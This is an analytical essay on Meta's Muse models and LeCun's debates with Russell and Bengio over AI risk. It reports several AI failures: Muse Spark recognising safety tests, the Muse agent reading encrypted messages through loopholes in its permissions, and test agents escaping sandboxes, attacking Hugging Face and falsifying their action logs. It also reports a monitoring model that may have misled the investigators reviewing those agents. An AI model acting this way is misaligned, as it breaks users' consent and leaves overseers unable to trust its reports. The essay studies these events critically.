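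A tenfold saving is large, but Llama 4 was a disappointing model, so it was easy to beat. Meta also said the recipe was much more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison. That would be more impressive, but the announcement included no figure for it.

During RL training, Meta tracked two numbers. Pass@1 is the share of problems the model solves in one attempt, and pass@16 is the share it solves at least once in sixteen. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about an 81% chance of solving it within sixteen. Some researchers suspect that RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. In that case, pass@1 would rise while pass@16 stayed flat, or fell as the model's attempts became more alike. For Muse Spark, both rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps.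 Accuracy also improved smoothly on a separate set of problems the model had not trained on. This is decent evidence that the model was not just memorising answers, although Meta did not explain in its announcement how different the separate problems were.

Long reasoning is expensive for a company with billions of users, so the lab rewarded correct answers and subtracted a penalty for thinking time. On AIME and some other tests, the result was a sequence of three stages:

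1. The model improved by thinking for longer.
2. The penalty began to dominate, and the model learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens.
3. It lengthened its reasoning again, starting from the compressed style, and became more accurate.

Meta calls the second stage "thought compression". It suggests that much of the early reasoning had been padding.

The lab also saves time by having several agents work on a problem in parallel. This uses more compute than a single agent but doesn't make the user wait longer. In this "Contemplating" mode, Muse Spark scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, and 38% on a test of scientific research. Meta admitted that the model was still behind in coding and in long tasks that an agent carries out by itself.

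### Muse Wonder, and what the programme costs

In July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that, by the company's own measurements, the model beat Google's latest Gemini at coding and reasoning. Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October, together with a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. It trained both at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power.

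Developers can raise a model's benchmark scores by training it on similar problems, without making it much better at anything else. To measure this, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) plots each model's average score on the kinds of task the lab focused on after pretraining against its average on tasks the lab had not targeted. It does this for Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort.

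More thinking improved both models on the unfamiliar tasks at a similar rate. But at any given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than the trend for Muse Spark would predict. Meta attributes this to the larger and stronger pretrained model that Muse Wonder Full starts from. If so, RL and longer thinking cannot fully replace pretraining.

The explanation is plausible, but comparing two models can't establish it, because they may differ in their data and later training as well as in size. Tasks that were "not targeted" also may not be new, since the pretraining data may include plenty of similar material. The result doesn't address LeCun's point about physical skill unless some of the unfamiliar tasks involve acting in the physical world, which seems unlikely for a model Meta sells as a personal and professional agent.

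Meta described Muse Wonder as leading on benchmarks for agents, memory and coding, but the strongest public models at the end of 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta has narrowed the gap considerably since Llama 4.

The effort is extremely expensive. Meta plans company-wide capital spending of $130–145 billion for 2026. A second, product-focused unit builds what an internal memo called a "data engine" to improve the models faster. Fortune notes that many observers saw this as Zuckerberg's hedge against relying entirely on MSL.

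Meta has also become less open. Anyone could download the Llama models, but Muse Spark is proprietary, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls a "clean break". Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models. Developers get Muse Wonder through Meta's paid services.

### Safety tests that the model recognised

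Zhao has said little in public about safety beyond his Threads post about aligning superintelligence "to empower people". That wording resembles Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, which promises "a new era of personal empowerment" and contrasts this with rivals who, in Meta's view, want to direct superintelligence centrally. But giving people control of a system does not ensure that it will do what they want.

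The lab's formal policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, sets out which threats Meta considers, how the company tests for them and what results would prevent a release. Before launching Muse Spark, Meta tested it with and without its safeguards and found that the model reliably refused dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons. Meta also concluded that the model had neither the independent ability nor the "hazardous tendencies" needed to carry out a serious cyberattack or escape human control.

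Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before its launch and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was testing it.

Meta released the model anyway, arguing that recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently because of it. Its own follow-up found early signs of such an effect, but only in a few alignment tests, none of which concerned the hazardous abilities or tendencies relevant to the launch decision. Meta concluded that the matter deserved more research but didn't justify delaying the release.

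Zhao's 2022 paper offers a useful way to think about this, although Meta doesn't draw the connection. Tests and ordinary use are two distributions, and Muse Spark can often tell them apart. The difference matters if it changes what the model does. Meta's argument is strongest for abilities, because a model that can't break into a network will fail whether or not it recognises a test, although a capable model could fail on purpose. The argument is much weaker for tendencies. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test will produce the same reassuring results that Meta relied on, and the follow-up had already found that awareness of being tested could affect some results.

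### The Muse agent

In September 2026 Meta launched a consumer agent, also called Muse, which can shop, book appointments and answer email for its users. It had more than ten million downloads by mid-November, and about a quarter of account holders used it daily.

*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reviews more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by the Muse agent. The agent had been sending one employee messages about fishing weather when it added balances for two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. It reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not knowingly given it access to.

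Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called these "isolated incidents". He said the agent could enter other apps only with explicit permission, and that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, which Meta had already dealt with. Reuters, for which Paul was writing, could not establish whether the bank balances belonged to real people. They may well have been hallucinations, since language models do invent precise-looking figures.

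Hallucination can't explain the Signal messages, because Reuters reproduced the behaviour with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI. When testers asked for the messages on an Android phone, the agent bypassed Meta's tool for connecting apps and read them from the phone's notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and accessibility settings. In each case it had a permission from the initial setup, so Roberts's statement was narrowly accurate. But a user who allows notifications has not obviously agreed to let an agent read encrypted conversations.

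Meta advertises similar persistence in Muse Wonder, which it says will try other approaches and work through obstacles. An agent needs some persistence to be useful, but it also needs to recognise when an obstacle is there for a reason. Meta dismissed the agent-safety specialists from Virtue AI within weeks of Muse Wonder's launch.

Zuckerberg has rejected calls for industry-wide safety standards. He argues that companies already have good reasons to build safe products, because they want customers' trust and want to avoid legal trouble. He also points to the separate virtual computer on which each Muse agent runs. His legal argument is hard to reconcile with Muse's terms of service, which make users responsible for what the agent does.

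## LeCun's dismissal of existential risk, and the replies

LeCun accepts that machines may one day exceed human intelligence, but he gives almost no weight to existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. He called the idea "complete B.S." in a Wall Street Journal interview summarised in Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*. He is confident because he thinks nobody would be foolish enough to build a dangerous superintelligence without safeguards, whereas Zuckerberg expects companies to build safe products out of self-interest. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, both take existential risk seriously.

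### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun made his best-known argument with the neuroscientist Tony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and wrote that it doesn't supply the goal itself. They argued that people assume an intelligent machine would want power because intelligence and social dominance went together in primate evolution. AI, they noted, never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct.

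LeCun and Zador concluded from the behavior of other intelligent animals that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador did worry about AI weapons, lost jobs and inequality, and thought the fear of a robot takeover distracted people from these.

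Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, answered them that autumn in a Facebook thread, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces. He asked readers to imagine a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan then includes pressing the button, although nobody gave it a survival instinct or a desire for power.

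Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, and the person will switch the robot off on the way with probability *p*. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button and incurs a penalty *c*, its reward is 1 − *c*. It therefore presses the button whenever *c* is smaller than *p*. In Russell's example *c* is zero, so the robot presses the button if there is any chance of being switched off.

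LeCun replied that *c* would not be zero, because one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a super-intelligent machine without safeguard terms in its objective. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes. He also had some fallbacks:

- The robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Its designers can add new terms to the objective when it does something they didn't foresee.
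- Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack.
- A second AI, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

Zador added that killing people would be a risky and unnatural way to protect a coffee delivery, and that a sufficiently powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Zador had unintentionally found the weak point in LeCun's answer. If the designers put a heavy penalty on harming the person and none on locking the door, the robot will lock the door. The safeguards have to cover every route to the same result, including those nobody has thought of.

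Russell was right that a machine can be dangerous without wishing to dominate. But his example assumes a capable planner with one fixed goal, and LeCun objected that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Systems were trained in advance to optimise an objective, then carried out their tasks without regard to it. That was a fair description in 2019, but it doesn't fit the agents of 2026 well, some of which spend days looking for a way to finish a task.

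### Safety as part of the cost

LeCun's 2022 design turns the safeguard terms into an engineering proposal. One could write its cost function as

*C* = (distance from the goal) + λ₁*g*₁ + λ₂*g*₂ + …

Each *g* is a guardrail, a number that rises when a predicted state breaks some rule, and each λ sets how much that rule matters. LeCun contrasts this with language models. In 2023 he said that they were not controllable and that users might easily overcome any guardrails placed on them (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*).

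An advantage of the design is that the system checks the predicted result of an action against the rules before it acts. This should work well for a rule such as "move the arm slowly when someone is within a metre", because engineers know how to measure speed and distance. It's much less clear how to measure whether a machine is misleading its owner.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes focuses on the Intrinsic Cost module, the part of the cost that LeCun keeps fixed. Byrnes grants that the design might lead to AI that is controllable and even kind, but argues that this would require solving a hard technical problem, because nobody knows how to write or train a cost that produces the intended motives.

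The cost is hard to write by hand because the system learns its own representation of the world, a list of numbers in which no entry is labeled "this person is frightened". The obvious alternative is to train the cost from examples, and LeCun had suggested in 2019 that part of the objective should be trainable. But a learned cost is only an approximation, and a planner that searches for low-cost states will tend to find the places where the approximation is wrong. The reward models that Zhao worked on at OpenAI have the same weakness.

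LeCun thought other AI systems could help set the objectives, much as one network in a generative adversarial network learns to spot the fakes that the other, the generator, produces. Bengio replied that such learned evaluators tend to be biased, and that training a generator against a fixed one doesn't work. He was still hopeful about learned values and called for more research.

Byrnes's objection is convincing. LeCun has placed the problem in a specific part of the system, where engineers can at least inspect it, but he hasn't solved it. One response to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might help. These changes are untested because nobody has yet built the full architecture.

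### Jet engines and second chances

LeCun, whose father was an aeronautical engineer, likes to compare AI with the turbojet. He told Kahn and other reporters in Paris that discussing the safety of superintelligence now was like asking about the safety of jet engines in 1930, before anyone had invented one. Careful engineering later made jets extremely reliable. He expects the same of AI, but says AI first has to become smarter than a house cat. In 2023 TechSpot quoted him as saying "you just don't build it" if a system turns out to be dangerous.

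He had made the same point to Russell and Bengio, writing that without even the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) opened with this line. But LeCun published a design himself three years later, and Byrnes found a specific problem in it. 1930 is also a slightly poor choice of year, because Frank Whittle applied for his turbojet patent that January.

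Bengio replied in 2019 that a badly chosen objective did limited, local damage when people had only weak tools, but that more powerful systems can more easily exploit a flaw in their objective, and the damage may be so large that there is little time or warning in which to correct it. He also changed his mind about timing after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and by mid-2023 he thought superhuman AI could be 5 to 20 years away. Hinton, who left Google that year to speak freely about the dangers, had once expected superhuman AI to take 30 to 50 years or more. He argues that people usually get something entirely new wrong the first time, and that doing so with machines smarter than themselves would be too dangerous.

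This is a serious problem for the jet comparison. Aircraft engineers learned a great deal from crashes, but those crashes left the rest of the world intact, and engines can't resist investigation. Yet the idea that there is only one chance assumes a fairly sudden step from systems that people can correct to systems they can't. If AI improves gradually, smaller failures will come first, and LeCun's optimism is reasonable provided developers learn from them quickly enough.

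Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's new research on safer AI had improved his outlook by "a big margin". He is optimistic about a particular technical remedy, though, and still thinks the danger needs one.

### Openness and regulation

LeCun also thinks the warnings help large companies concentrate power. In 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft and others supported licences for training very large models. LeCun told the reporters in Paris that these supporters wanted to quash open-source models and poorer start-ups. He wants governments to regulate the uses of AI and leave research alone. Kahn noted that Meta, then LeCun's employer, had a commercial interest in openness too.

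The dispute moved to legislation in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut down the copies under their control. The state could have sued them if their carelessness led to mass casualties or comparable disasters. LeCun opposed the bill, saying it would regulate research because of an illusory existential risk and would harm open-source AI. Hinton and Bengio supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

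Supporters of such laws worry about misuse as well as rogue machines. A developer can't recall a model once anyone can download it, and users can train away its refusals. Two US senators had already asked Meta in 2023 whether it had released the first Llama irresponsibly. Meta had meant the model only for approved researchers, but it soon leaked, and the senators feared that criminals would use it for scams, disinformation and cyberattacks.

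LeCun answers that the good guys will have better AI than the bad guys. This may well hold for spam filters, but it is less reassuring where attack is easier than defence, as it probably is with biological weapons. His arguments about machine motives don't help here, because a terrorist using AI already has a motive to do harm. He makes a stronger case about the danger of concentrated power, which Bengio also named in 2019 and which would remain even if every model were perfectly obedient.

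LeCun's account of why people issue the warnings has shifted, and he no longer seems to suspect a clever commercial plan. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling talk of extinction by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He thinks Amodei is "completely deluded" and blames effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, many of whose members worry about AI. Some executives may be cynical and others sincere, but the same warning can't easily be both a ploy and a delusion. In either case, the executives' motives don't show whether their warnings are right.

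LeCun also thinks frightening people is itself harmful. *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) reports his view that predictions of mass unemployment are making high-school students depressed.

### The Munk Debate

LeCun argued his case before a large audience on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against it.

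The two opponents had different reasons. Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time. According to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, but said that people would keep it docile. He put the risk of extinction from AI at about the same level as that from an asteroid, which Tegmark gave as one in 100 million.

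| | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

LeCun and Mitchell won because the debate's rules give victory to the side that gains votes, but nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. The result means very little, because the voting system failed on the night and the organisers asked for the second vote by email. Von Wendt notes that nobody knows how many people answered. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinion, but that is the net shift, and more people may have changed their minds in opposite directions. Before the debate, 92% had said they were open to changing their minds.

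### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated from other systems. Hundreds of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he considered "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing "exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity.

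METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) makes it possible to check much of this. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

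LeCun was right about the leaks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had a warning in early July, when agents caused an outage on one of its internal systems. The company looked into the outage, paused some of its tests and wiped the system. After a restart on 7 July, agents were exchanging messages again by the next evening. For the test, OpenAI had also turned off its filters against hacking, which METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The investigation did not cover whether better safeguards would have prevented the whole incident.

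LeCun was wrong that the agents did exactly as asked. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only one specified flaw in each target, and any other approach would count as a failure. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and did it anyway. LeCun's version has some support, since perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and an agent may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations. They may therefore have been doing what their training rewarded rather than what people had told them to do.

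Their motives fit both sides of the 2019 argument. The agents mainly wanted to pass the test. Within hours they had found a way to cheat, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked. None of this resembles a wish to rule, and some agents risked their own chances to get information for the others. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. LeCun and Zador could fairly cite this as support.

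Russell could claim more support. An ordinary goal was enough to make the agents seek access to other people's computers and ways to hide what they had done. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false records of the agents' actions. These were small tests aimed at the automated scorer, but false records would also make it harder for a person to see what an agent had done.

The investigation also tested, on a small scale, LeCun's idea that AI can police AI. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. A specialised monitor might do better, but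 METR's experience gives no reason to think it would always succeed.

The larger difficulty is that LeCun's own explanation conflicts with one of his reasons for having no concerns, that developers are competent enough to take precautions. In 2019 he thought only a fantasy world would contain people clever enough to build superintelligence and careless enough to omit the safeguards. In 2023 he was sure that people "are not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they hadn't thoroughly tested in sandboxes. He now says that some of the leading developers don't understand cybersecurity and that OpenAI's sandboxes were horribly designed.

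LeCun could reply that this was one of the smaller failures engineers learn from, and that Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. But the attack had already mostly subsided, because a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators the investigators identified, had stopped running early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why. Other agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after the 13th.
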